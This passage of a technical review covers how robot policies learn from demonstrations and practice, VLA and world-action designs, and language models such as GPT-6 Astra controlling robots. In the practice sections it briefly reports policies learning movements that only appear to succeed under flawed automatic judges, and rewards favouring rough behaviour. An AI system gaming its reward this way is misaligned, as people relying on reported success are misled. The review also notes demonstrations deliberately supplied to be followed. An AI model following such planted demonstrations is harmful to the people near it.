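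A shortcut can do damage even when the robot is attempting the right task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the training data, horizontal pulls coincided with a white background. When the background was white, the robot often pulled horizontally even though another book lay on top, and that book fell. It succeeded in 44% of attempts. The demonstrations showed how people pulled the book but not why, and the background predicted the direction well enough for the robot to rely on it instead.

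*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addressed that problem with a method that estimates how the robot's success rate would change if a given demonstration counted for slightly more in training. After the researchers used it to find the harmful demonstrations and rebalance the data, success rose to 84%. The harmful demonstrations had all succeeded when a person performed them, so checking each one for success would not have found the problem.

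Low-quality demonstrations also usually harm behaviour cloning, according to Lyu and colleagues. Their own model gained 10% from such demonstrations by using them only to learn how the world responds to movements, not to copy the movements. *JEDI* (2026) describes a method for giving a robot new demonstrations without retraining it, and warns that the robot will also follow wrong or harmful ones. Someone might supply these on purpose, as a later section discusses.

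None of these experiments measured habits that endanger people. A demonstrator who carries a knife point forward, or leaves it half over the edge of the counter, still passes a test that checks only whether the knife is on the counter. Behaviour cloning would copy these habits along with everything else in the demonstration. How often this happens after training on very large collections of home video is an open question.

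### Few examples of stopping or recovering

Robot datasets consist almost entirely of people successfully doing tasks, and nobody records an operator staying still because a request made no sense. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained policies an empty instruction in simulation. All six started moving in every episode, and five often completed a task nobody had asked for. Two of the policies used real instructions to choose between tasks, but they also moved when the instruction was impossible to carry out.

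Jang and colleagues then tried three remedies. Adding a prefix stopped none of the six policies. A separate gate kept the robot still with five of the six policies when it had no real task. Further training stopped one policy from completing unrequested tasks, but did not reliably keep the robot still, and the policy continued to start on impossible instructions.

A robot policy asked for something that isn't there may grasp an unrelated object or knock over an obstacle. *Leap-VLA* (2026) attributes this to training that never includes an impossible request. It partly fixes the problem with little extra work, by attaching instructions that mention absent objects to existing recordings and labelling them "do nothing".

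A task can also become impossible halfway through. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) compares normal runs with runs in which something the task requires is no longer true. Among pairs where the normal run succeeded and the other failed, the first 20 movements were similar in both runs for every policy, with mean similarity scores above 0.65. A failed run is therefore no evidence that the robot responded to the change, since it may well have moved toward the target as usual and fumbled later.

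*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a robot's movements before the robot makes them. In the paper's example of an error, a robot puts a plastic container in the oven instead of the drawer beside it. The system rewords the instruction in several ways, generates several action chunks for each wording, and runs the chunk that a second network scores as the best fit. This raised the success rate by 45 percentage points in real-world tests. As described, the system always runs the best available chunk, so the check helps the robot choose between the drawer and the oven but doesn't give it the option of doing nothing.

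Recovery has a similar gap in the data, and several 2026 projects try to fill it:

- *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) adds a small component that learns from the policy's own successes and failures when to back up. It increases the size of the policy by less than 1%.
- *ReCoVLA* (2026) trains a separate recovery skill in simulation for each type of failure. Its tests covered three tabletop tasks, with 20 trials per task for each method.
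- *RePO-VLA* (2026) trains on failed and recovered attempts together, and keeps the useful part of a failed attempt from before it went wrong.
- *Recova* (2026) asks a person to demonstrate a recovery when it has no suitable one, then trains on the answer.

These methods deal mainly with types of failure that somebody has already seen. *RePO-VLA*, for example, covers slipping grasps and misplaced grippers, but not tool misuse or a badly obstructed view. A robot in someone's home will presumably encounter new types of failure.

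### Human movements in a robot's body

A person can move quickly near other people partly because human arms are light and soft. If a person's hand and forearm weigh 2 kg and the moving part of a robot arm weighs 10 kg, the robot arm carries five times as much energy in the same motion. Most recordings also don't include force measurements, and images can't replace them because situations that look alike can involve quite different contact forces (*PSR*, 2026).

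*PAC-ACT* (2026) measured how hard policies trained by copying press during contact, using 60 newtons (N) as its safety threshold. A chunk-predicting policy of the type used with ALOHA had a median peak force of 105.4 N. Diffusion Policy and π0.5 had much lower medians, 6.8 N and 8.4 N, but all three policies had occasional peaks in the thousands of newtons. The highest, 8,452 N, equals the weight of about 860 kg, so it was probably a momentary spike or a measurement artifact. The reported shares of runs above 60 N (20% for the chunk-predicting policy, 56% for Diffusion Policy and 88% for π0.5) are hard to reconcile with the medians, so the exact ranking is doubtful. The results do seem to show that a policy can usually press gently but occasionally press far too hard.

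*SafeMimic* (2025) addresses the difference between human and robot bodies. It extracts the steps of a task from a person's demonstration, then has the robot search for its own way to do each one. A network trained in simulation checks candidate movements for safety before the robot tries them, and the robot backtracks when it gets stuck. This method worked better than the alternatives on seven household-style tasks. But neither *PAC-ACT* nor *SafeMimic* tested whether robots that copy human speed injure bystanders.

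### Learning from practice

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that it scores higher. Like DAgger, this exposes the policy to situations its own actions create, but a score replaces the expert. Developers usually start from a policy that has already learned part of the job by copying, because random movements would almost never get a plug into a socket.

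Many methods also train a critic, a network that estimates how well things will go after a given action. For a situation s, an action chunk a and an instruction c, it estimates

Q(s, a, c) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E means the average over possible outcomes, each r is a reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If success earns 1, everything else earns 0, and γ is 0.99, then an action chunk that leads to certain success 50 decisions later has a value of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. After each real movement, training shifts the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the new situation. Over many attempts, the value of a good ending spreads back to the early movements that made it possible.

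Practice on real robots involves real friction, cables and sockets, but it is slow because someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. *Recova* adds that exploring failures on hardware can cause damage. Simulation is cheaper and can't damage real objects, but a skill that works there may fail on a real robot if the simulator's physics or images are wrong.

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined the two. A robot stacked blocks, opened books, wiped a whiteboard, scooped snacks and drew circles, and people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers used these recordings to improve a video model that predicts what the cameras will show after a given movement. The policy then practised inside the video model, a second model judged which simulated attempts had succeeded, and the policy trained on those together with its real successes. Its success rate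 rose 39.2 percentage points above the starting policy's, and 11.6 of those points came from the simulated practice.

### Does practice on some tasks help with others?

Most such work improves one task at a time, which would be a poor way to prepare a general-purpose robot. In November 2026, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues tested whether practice on many tasks carries over to new ones (*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*). They started with π0.5, which succeeded about 30% of the time in a simulator where the robot picks up household objects, such as forks and boxes, in different rooms. They then had it practise on 1 to 144 combinations of object and room, depending on the run, with ten rounds of 20 attempts per combination. The largest run had 28,800 attempts. At a minute per attempt, that would take a real robot 20 days without a break.

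They compared three methods:

- *Filtered copying* keeps the robot's successful attempts and trains the policy to repeat them.
- *Best-of-N selection* leaves the policy unchanged and trains a critic. The policy proposes 32 action chunks, and the robot runs the one the critic rates highest.
- *Critic-guided training* uses the critic to change the policy itself, so that it produces highly rated chunks in the first place.

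All three methods improved the robot's performance on the tasks it practised. With several training tasks, critic-guided training beat filtered copying by 43 to 50 percentage points, and best-of-N selection beat it by 15 to 21. The methods differed more on tasks the robot had never practised. After practice on a single task, the policy often got worse at picking up other objects. With more training tasks, the two methods that use a critic also improved performance on new tasks, by up to 58 points over the starting policy for familiar objects in new rooms and up to 39 points for new objects. Filtered copying gained much less.

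The kind of variety mattered as well as the amount. Practice with many objects, each in one room, improved the robot's performance with new objects and in new rooms, but practice with one object in up to 16 rooms hardly helped with new objects. A new room mostly changes the camera images, whereas a new object may need a different grasp. Practice also carried over between objects of similar shape, such as from spatulas to knives.

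These averages don't show that performance fell on some tasks. On wine bottles, which the robot had not practised, both methods that change the policy did much worse than the starting policy. Critic-guided training reached only 12% after practice on 144 tasks. Best-of-N selection rose from 24% at an earlier stage to 44% once the practice included other bottle-like objects, such as soap dispensers. In a second simulator, where the tasks were less alike, Korniak and colleagues found forgetting on unpractised tasks but no such gains.

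The study gives good evidence that practice can produce general improvement, at least among related tasks. But it covers only simulated manipulation, its main results concern picking things up, and the starting policy could already do the practice tasks some of the time. The method still needs to be tested on real robots and on tasks they can't yet do at all.

### Hazards that practice adds

A robot learning by trial and error will make mistakes that break objects and wear out motors, and that could injure people nearby, so developers limit what it can do while it learns. The *JEDI* team's precautions for running its arms would also suit practice: a bounded workspace, limits on speed and turning force, an emergency stop and human supervision. These precautions work independently of the policy, so they still apply when the policy is wrong. Practice in simulation avoids the immediate danger,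 but the robot may meet some hazards for the first time in the real world.

The other difficulty is the reward. If it depends only on whether the plug ends up in the socket, a gentle push and a violent one earn the same reward. With discounting, the violent push scores higher if it is quicker. At a discount factor γ of 0.99, success after 20 decisions is worth 0.82 at the start, compared with 0.61 for success after 50. Training will tend to move the policy towards whatever scores higher, including rough behaviour that no demonstrator showed.

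Developers can add some of the missing requirements to the score. *PAC-ACT* penalised excessive force during practice, and the median peak force for its chunk-predicting policy fell from 105.4 N to 20.7 N. The highest peak was still 120.9 N, twice the safety threshold. People also want a robot not to scratch the table, block a doorway or frighten the dog, but somebody has to think of each requirement and find a way to measure it before it can be added to the score.

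Automatic judges also make errors. Guo and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf vision-language model did not recognise success accurately enough until they trained it on labelled attempts. Video models trained mostly on successful demonstrations also tend to predict that a movement will work when the object would actually slip. A policy that practises with either model can learn movements that only appear to succeed. Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by including real failures in the training data, which required the robot to fail on real hardware first.

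Practice also changes a policy that people may already have tested. The wine-bottle result suggests that a robot can improve on average while getting worse at something it could already do, so safety test results from before the practice may no longer hold.

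## Robot controllers built from language and video models

Whether a network learns by copying or by practice, it rarely starts from scratch. Before π0.5 trained on any demonstrations, part of it had learned from images and text on the web and could tell a watering can from a kettle. Few robot datasets are varied enough to teach that, so developers take a pretrained model and train it further to output movements. The kind of model they start from and the way they get movements out of it both affect what the robot can do without new demonstrations.

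### From a sentence to a motor command

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 following the instruction "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin.

A VLA of the π0 type, now the most common layout, first shrinks each camera image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The network then converts each patch and each word of the instruction into a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a review of current designs, gives about 700 vectors as a typical input for two camera views, the text and the actions.

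At this point the vector for "can" has nothing to do with the patches that show the can. The network relates them through attention. In each layer, vector i becomes a mixture of information from the others:

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

The network computes q, k and v from each vector using numbers it learned in training. The score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in q, measures how relevant vector j is to vector i. A patch whose score is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight, because e³ is about 20. The vectors produced after many layers are the internal features. Those for the patches around the handle should reflect that this is the thing to grasp, and those for the patches around the green bin should reflect that this is where it goes.

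A second, smaller network uses the features to produce an action chunk by flow matching. Apollo 2 needs more numbers per movement than π0's 18 because each of its five-fingered hands has 22 degrees of freedom. Finally, a conventional controller at each joint compares the target position with the measured position and drives the motor to reduce the difference.

### Movements written as text

Early VLAs used a single network. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) output movements as text. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives a sample output: "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". Each number specifies one of 256 levels for one quantity, such as how far the gripper should move along an axis. If the levels span 20 cm, each is about 0.8 mm wide. A short program turns the text back into a command.

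RT-2 represents robot actions as tokens, so its developers could train it on robot recordings and web data together, with the same loss they would use for predicting words. Tokens also avoid the problem of averaging two good actions into a bad one, because the network can give left and right a 50% chance each and then pick one. RT-2 learned a great deal about what things are from its web pretraining. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) cites the instruction to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, which RT-2 could follow because it had learned her face from web data and the movement from robot data. The paper adds that vision-language-action models (VLAs) fail at "untie the shoelace" if nobody recorded a robot untying one. Photographs and captions contain little information about how a lace moves when someone pulls it.

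Writing actions as tokens was also slow. A language model generates one token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) at a time, and RT-2's largest version managed only one to three actions a second. At one token per number, a chunk of 50 steps for a two-armed robot with fourteen numbers per step would take 700 tokens. The usual loss for text also ignores the distance between numbers. If the right answer is 128, it penalizes probability misplaced on 127 as much as probability misplaced on 5. Newer methods such as FAST compress whole chunks into fewer tokens, which makes this approach more practical.

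### A separate network for movement

π0 and its successors, and NVIDIA's GR00T models for humanoids, combine a pretrained vision-language model with a separate action network. In the most common version, each part has its own weights, but the action network can attend to the features of the vision-language model at every layer. Decisions are faster than with movements written as text, because the small network produces a whole chunk at once. NVIDIA gives about 190 milliseconds per chunk for π0.5, while Ye and colleagues put current VLAs at up to 20 or more decisions a second on consumer graphics cards, so hardware and settings clearly matter. A person's hand moving at one metre a second travels 19 cm in 190 milliseconds.

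Adding the action network can damage what the model already knows. The new network starts out random, so its early errors are large, and training passes corrections from those errors back into the vision-language model. These corrections can overwrite features that the model needs for recognising objects or understanding instructions. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. π0.5 and similar systems reduce it in three ways:

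- Training blocks corrections from the action network before they reach the vision-language model.
- The vision-language model learns about movement separately, by predicting compressed action tokens. The robot doesn't need these tokens when it runs, because the action network produces the movements.
- The vision-language model keeps practising on ordinary images and text alongside the robot data.

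Results from RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on open-ended tasks with real robots, suggest that such measures matter. In April 2026, the original π0 was rated 1475. A version that used the same vision-language model but output FAST tokens instead of using flow matching was rated 1592, and π0.5 was rated 1622. If the ratings work as they do in chess, the 117-point gap between the first two means the higher-rated policy wins about two-thirds of comparisons. NVIDIA takes this gap as evidence that tokens preserve more of the pretraining.

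Even with its knowledge intact, a VLA has to learn from robot data how words relate to movement. VLM4VLA, a study that NVIDIA cites, found that starting from a pretrained vision-language model helps, but that the model's scores on general image and language tests poorly predict how well the robot will do. When Ye and colleagues gave pretrained VLAs unfamiliar tasks, the robots often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was. Similarly, the three policies described earlier went for a Coke can when told to move a spoon. Grasping dominates the training data, so the policy defaults to it when the instruction doesn't match anything it was trained on.

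Language is also a vague way to specify a movement. "Put the watering can in the green bin" leaves open whether the can should stand upright, which way the spout should point, and which bin to use if there are two. π0.7, a later model in the family, uses an image generator to show how the scene should look after the next step. The action network then works towards that picture. Using these pictures made training faster and helped the robot follow complicated instructions better.

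### Predicting the scene and the movement together

A world-action model takes this idea further by starting from a video model. Video models learn how scenes change, which photographs can't show. NVIDIA tested Veo 3.1, a Google video generator with no special robot training. It gave Veo a picture of a robot arm beside a toaster and asked for the arm to push down the lever and then pick up an orange. The resulting video got the general task mostly right, with the arm moving smoothly to both objects in the correct order. But it portrayed that particular robot poorly. The lever didn't go all the way down, the arm sometimes seemed to pull it up, and the two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand.

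DreamZero, the system that Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA, starts from a video model called Wan with 14 billion adjustable numbers. Further training on robot recordings teaches it to predict the coming camera images and the robot's actions together. Mathematically, this joint prediction splits into two parts:

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

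The first part is the chance of a particular future video, given what the cameras have shown and what the user asked for. The second is the chance of a set of actions, given that video. The second part does not include the user's instruction. Once the video shows the can going into the green bin, finding the joint movements that would produce it requires no understanding of "green" or "bin". In principle, then, the model mainly needs robot data to learn what this robot looks like as it moves and which joint movements cause which changes in the image. DreamZero trains one network on both parts at once, so the two are less separate in practice.

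When the robot runs, the network refines noisy video and noisy actions together into a 1.6-second chunk. The robot carries out the actions, and the real camera images then replace the predicted ones in the network's memory. Otherwise, each prediction would build on the errors of the last, and the predicted scene would drift from the real one.

Generating video is slow. The first version of DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds per chunk, too long for a robot to react to changes around it. Ye and colleagues cut this to 150 milliseconds, or about seven decisions a second, using two high-end data-centre chips. Much of the gain came from using fewer refinement steps. Going from four steps to one reduced average progress at clearing a table from 83% to 52%, but training the network to predict clean actions while the video was still mostly noise raised it to 74%. Other world-action models that generate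 video take 590 to 800 milliseconds per chunk, according to NVIDIA. Fast-WAM avoids the delay by predicting video only during training, and in simulation it nearly matched a similar model that generates video as it runs.

### Does starting from video help?

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5 on the same 500 hours of recordings from a two-armed robot, then tested all three in new places with new objects. On the kinds of task in the recordings, DreamZero completed 62.2% of each task on average, and the best VLA completed 27.4%. On ten tasks absent from the recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%.

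These are scores for partial progress, and completed tasks were rarer. The team also used a different, one-armed robot to try 20 tasks, twice each, whose verbs did not occur in the training data. DreamZero completed nine of 40 attempts (22.5%), GR00T five and π0.5 three. The ranking is plausible, but a few lucky attempts could change the size of the gap.

The recordings also suited DreamZero, because the team deliberately collected varied activity with little repetition, while VLAs usually learn from many repeats of each task. When the team added 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations for each of three tasks, DreamZero was about level with the best VLA at folding shirts and clearing tables, and well ahead only at packing fruit. Video pretraining seems to help most when there is little robot data for the task. On RoboArena, which is separate from the team's own tests, DreamZero had a rating of 1750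 in April 2026, 128 points above π0.5.

Most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video. If the video showed the gripper closing beside the can, the arm did the same. A version built on a smaller video model, with 5 billion adjustable numbers, produced more false predictions and made 21% progress on simple tasks, compared with 50% for the full-sized version. Better video models should therefore make better policies. A person could also inspect the predicted video to see what the robot is about to do, but the model makes seven predictions a second, so checking them all would require another program.

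DreamZero still has trouble with work that needs better than centimetre precision, such as inserting a key. Its visual memory covers only about six seconds, so it can't keep track of a long job by itself.

### A planner above the policy

Tidying a room takes minutes and involves many separate movements. Two-level systems give the long job to a planner, a slower model that breaks it into steps and directs the policy that moves the robot. Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, consists of three models:

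- **Gemini Robotics ER 2** is the planner. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it builds on the general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash. It takes in text, images, video and sound, but outputs only text, so it can't move a joint itself.
- **Gemini Robotics 2** is the VLA, which turns camera images and short instructions into movements of the arms, hands and legs.
- **Gemini Robotics On-Device 2** is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, for places with a slow internet connection or none.

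The planner passes its commands to the VLA in ordinary language. Developers register the VLA as a tool, just as a chatbot can have a web search tool (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). The planner calls the tool with an instruction, then monitors the video feed and plans the next step while the robot moves.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) gives an example from the previous generation. A user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London. The planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the vision-language-action model (VLA) to pack the rain jacket. The VLA divides this instruction into steps that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. It can also generate a short text description of the next motion, such as moving the gripper to the left, before it moves. Generating these descriptions improved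 performance on tasks with several steps, probably because "move left" is easier to translate into joint movements than "sort the clothes".

The planner retains nearly all of a general-purpose model's knowledge, and robot training is less likely to damage that knowledge because the planner never has to output joint positions. The planner can also have the VLA repeat a failed step. A VLA that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step job in about 35% of attempts. With one retry for each failed step, the success rate rises to 99% for each step and about 90% for the whole job. This assumes that the planner detects every failure and that the failed attempt broke nothing.

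Noticing failures is still difficult. Hansen and Xu tested whether ER 2 could tell from a moment of video how complete a task was, using five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%, and it was right 57.4% of the time. It was better at finding the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. Stopping that late would add almost 50 ml too much from a jug that pours 50 ml a second. If the planner wrongly concludes that the can is in the bin, the next step starts from a situation the plan didn't allow for. A text command also can't easily convey the exact angle of a spout or how hard to squeeze, so the policy has to work out these details itself.

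Delay is another drawback. In the first Gemini Robotics model, from 2025, a large network in the cloud and a small one on the robot together took about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into an action chunk. Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, still uses one model to follow the workflow and another to move the arms and hands, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). It also runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, so every command has to cross a network.

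### Moving to a new body

A planner's text works for any robot, but joint commands suit only one body. Training on data from several robots together helps with this problem. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a pair of ALOHA arms could do tasks that people had recorded only on a pair of Franka arms, and vice versa. The humanoid, which had the least data, gained the most from other robots' recordings. However, a training method for matching movements between bodies helped the humanoid less than the other robots, perhaps because its body was too different from theirs.

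On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, according to Parada. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that success on two new robots rose with the hours of data per task. On the SO101, a small low-cost arm, it rose from 6.7% to 53.3%, but the robot still failed almost half the time. On the Dexmate, it rose from 24.4% to 75.6%. The previous on-device model reached only 6.7% and 33.3% on the same robots, respectively. The new model remains limited on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, points out in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

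DreamZero needed even less data to adapt to a new robot. Ye and colleagues trained it further on 55 recordings from a robot called YAM, about 30 minutes in total, covering 11 tasks. YAM could then follow instructions about objects that were not in those recordings, including pumpkins and teddy bears. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network could already predict how the scene should change and only had to learn how YAM's joints produce that change. But the test covered only variants of picking things up and putting them down, and YAM, like the original robot, has two arms with two-fingered grippers. The researchers expect a robot with more joints to need more data.

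The DreamZero experiments also tested whether the model could learn new tasks from video alone, without recorded actions. With 12 minutes of video of people doing nine unfamiliar tasks, average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With 20 minutes of video of another robot doing them, it rose to 55.4%. The standard errors are 8 to 10 percentage points, so part of the gain could be chance. If the gain holds up with more data, robots could learn new tasks from ordinary video of people.

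## General-purpose language models controlling robots directly

The policies described so far learned movement from recordings of robots or people. Researchers have also connected robots to general-purpose language models that lack this training. In direct control, the language model chooses the robot's movements without a learned robot policy. In hybrid control, it supervises, corrects or commands a learned policy.

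Language models have helped to run robots since before ChatGPT. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* gives the example of SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model broke the job of cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag. Newer models can also output the positions the gripper should move to. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, describe how this works with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

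1. The model receives the instruction, the camera images and the measured position of each hand.
2. It replies with a change for each hand: a distance in metres along three axes, a rotation, and how far to open the gripper.
3. Conventional software adds that change to the hand's current position and works out joint angles that would bring the hand there. It rejects movements that break a joint limit, and carries out the others in steps of at most 1 cm.
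4. New images go back to the model, along with the distance by which the hand missed its target.

By default, one reply from the model can move a robot's hand up to 10 cm. With only ordinary colour images, Astra needed about 35 replies per attempt on four demanding kitchen tasks in simulation. So even in direct control, the model usually just picks targets, and the sort of software found in any factory arm drives the motors to reach them.

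### What the model gets to command

An Anthropic study from July 2026 shows how much the form of the commands matters. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, connected twelve language models to simulated robots in several ways:

- The model sets motor forces or hand movements itself, one step at a time.
- It writes a Python program that reads the sensors and moves the robot.
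- It trains a new policy by reinforcement learning and then runs it.
- It sends commands, such as a walking speed and direction, to a policy that somebody has already trained.

A program or a trained policy can respond to every sensor reading, so the language model only has to get the program or the command right beforehand.

The study's composite score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score averages results from very different robots and tasks, so it is better for comparing models than for judging what any of them can do. When the models moved a robot arm directly in 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, the best of them succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%), and several never succeeded. The newer models could keep a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds by writing a Python controller. No model got a humanoid to stand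 up from the floor.

A small addition to the interface could change these results a lot. Berman and colleagues let the models place a cursor on the gripper camera's image and read off the object and distance at that point. On ten of the kitchen tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Giving the models similar information in picture form, as depth maps and coloured outlines around the objects, hardly helped.

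*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026) compared three kinds of commands that the same model could give a robot. On RoboDojo, the set of simulated tabletop tasks introduced earlier, Astra succeeded 9.7% of the time when it had to give joint angles, 15.6% when it gave target positions for the hand, and 18.1% when it gave a direction and a distance. Direction and distance may have worked best because people usually describe movement that way and hardly ever by joint angles.

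How a language model works with a learned policy matters at least as much. When Astra only set subgoals for π0.5 and let it carry them out unchecked, the pair succeeded 5.8% of the time, no better than the 6.9% π0.5 achieved alone. When Astra reviewed π0.5's proposed movements four at a time and could change or reject them, success rose to 25.8%.

Supervision can also make a good policy worse. Berman and colleagues had language models supervise MolmoAct, a VLA, on the kitchen tasks it already knew, and every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode movements that would have worked. The strongest language models did help on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, although each model had only 36 attempts.

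### Astra on simulated arms

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and several groups soon tested it on robot benchmarks. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) ran it on ten tasks from the RoboLab benchmark, five times each. The tasks required a single simulated arm to pick out and move particular objects, stack blocks in order and reorient mugs. On its own, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, compared with 18 for π0.5 and 17 for the world-action model DreamZero.

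RoboLab supplies no training data, so the two learned policies relied on what they had learned from a different collection of recordings. The tasks also depend more on choosing the right object than on delicate movement. Under these conditions, π0.5 was little help to Astra, and the two together succeeded 46 times.

The same team got the opposite ranking on ten RoboDojo tasks, which use two arms and include folding clothes. Hybrid control succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts (48%) and direct control in 13 (26%). This time π0.5 had trained on RoboDojo's own demonstrations, though published results suggest it would have succeeded only about 16% of the time by itself. In the hybrid runs, π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the movements and Astra supplied the rest.

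Partial-credit scores for single tasks help explain the difference. Hybrid control scored 100 to direct control's 40 at folding clothes, and 64 to 12 at building a tower. But Astra alone scored 100 at sorting objects into classes, while the hybrid scored 71. A learned policy seems to help when the movement is the hard part and the policy has practised something like it.

The highest RoboDojo figure, 81.9%, comes from the Joint Research Team, which gave Astra two advantages. Before the test, the model studied the demonstrations that developers normally use to train policies. It wrote itself a package of notes, example movements, reference images and small programs, which it could consult during every attempt. Its weights did not change. The team also allowed ten times the usual number of steps. These results all come from RoboDojo:

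| Study | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Galbot Team | Ten selected tasks, Astra alone | 26% |
| Galbot Team | The same ten tasks, Astra with π0.5 | 48% |
| Zhou and colleagues | All 42 tasks, Astra alone with demonstrations | 26.9% |
| Joint Research Team | Astra alone, no demonstrations | 15.6% |
| Joint Research Team | Astra alone with demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Joint Research Team | Astra with π0.5 and demonstrations | 54.2% |
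| Joint Research Team | Astra alone with demonstrations and ten times the steps | 81.9% |

The 26% and the 26.9% come from different tasks, and only Zhou and colleagues provided demonstrations, so neither result replicates the other. The Galbot Team took six of its ten tasks from the group where π0.5 did worst, so its average is a poor guide to results on the whole benchmark. The published scores for learned policies come from runs with the ordinary step limit, so the 81.9% doesn't establish a lead over them. The Joint Research Team also tested Astra on RoboLab and describes its success as only moderate, which suggests that the ten tasks behind the Galbot Team's 98% were among the easier ones.

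Rankings on RoboDojo also depend on which tasks its designers included. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that Astra, which briefly led the leaderboard, did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but badly on tasks that need precision. With a couple more precision tasks, another model could have ranked first.

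Extra steps help because Astra often notices that something went wrong and tries again. They roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, from about 27%. If every task were equally hard and each standard-length stretch were an independent attempt, ten stretches would give a success rate of 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%. The actual rate is lower partly because some mistakes are permanent. In one run, a cup tipped over and spilled its liquid, and Astra righted the cup and kept pouring but could not recover what had spilled. In another, Astra had already hung a pair of headphones on their stand, but pulled them off when it went back to adjust an earcup.

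### Hours of computing for seconds of movement

In most of these simulations, time stops while the language model works out its reply. The Galbot Team recorded how long that takes in a test where Astra had to walk a simulated humanoid through an obstacle course. Each reply described half a second of whole-body motion in 1,625 numbers, which a learned controller then tried to follow. The last attempt took 250 calls, averaging 39.86 seconds each, for 30 seconds of movement:

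250 × 39.86 s = 9,965 s ≈ 2.8 hours

That is about 330 seconds of computing for each second of motion. The robot carried out only 0.12 seconds of each reply before the next call. Even if it had carried out the full half second each time, the model would still have been 80 times too slow. The robot stayed upright but stopped 6.5 metres short of the goal. A specialised motion generator, which plans in about 0.08 seconds, reached the goal in 13 seconds.

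Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 decisions a second. Their models made 0.2 to 0.4, so they would need to be 200 to 400 times faster. For balancing, the researchers paused the simulator to find out what the models could do if speed were no obstacle. They did not pause it for the robot arm, which stays where it is when a reply comes late.

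A robot arm can stay still while the model computes, but its surroundings may change in the meantime. RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, for which Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computing. To see how such delays would matter in a home, the Joint Research Team built a simulated flat where time keeps running while the model computes. Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, but the robot did not turn off the burner until about 90 seconds after the egg was done, by which time the egg had charred. In another run, the robot left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to a table. The refrigerator was closed by the end, so a test of only the final state would not have detected the problem.

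Better software can remove some of the delay without a new model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. New control tools let it adjust the speed of movement and send several commands without waiting for another reply each time. Success rose from five attempts in ten to all ten, and the average computing cost fell from $164 to $13. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, which is still slow for this task. Ten attempts is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a fourfold gain in speed.

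### On real robots

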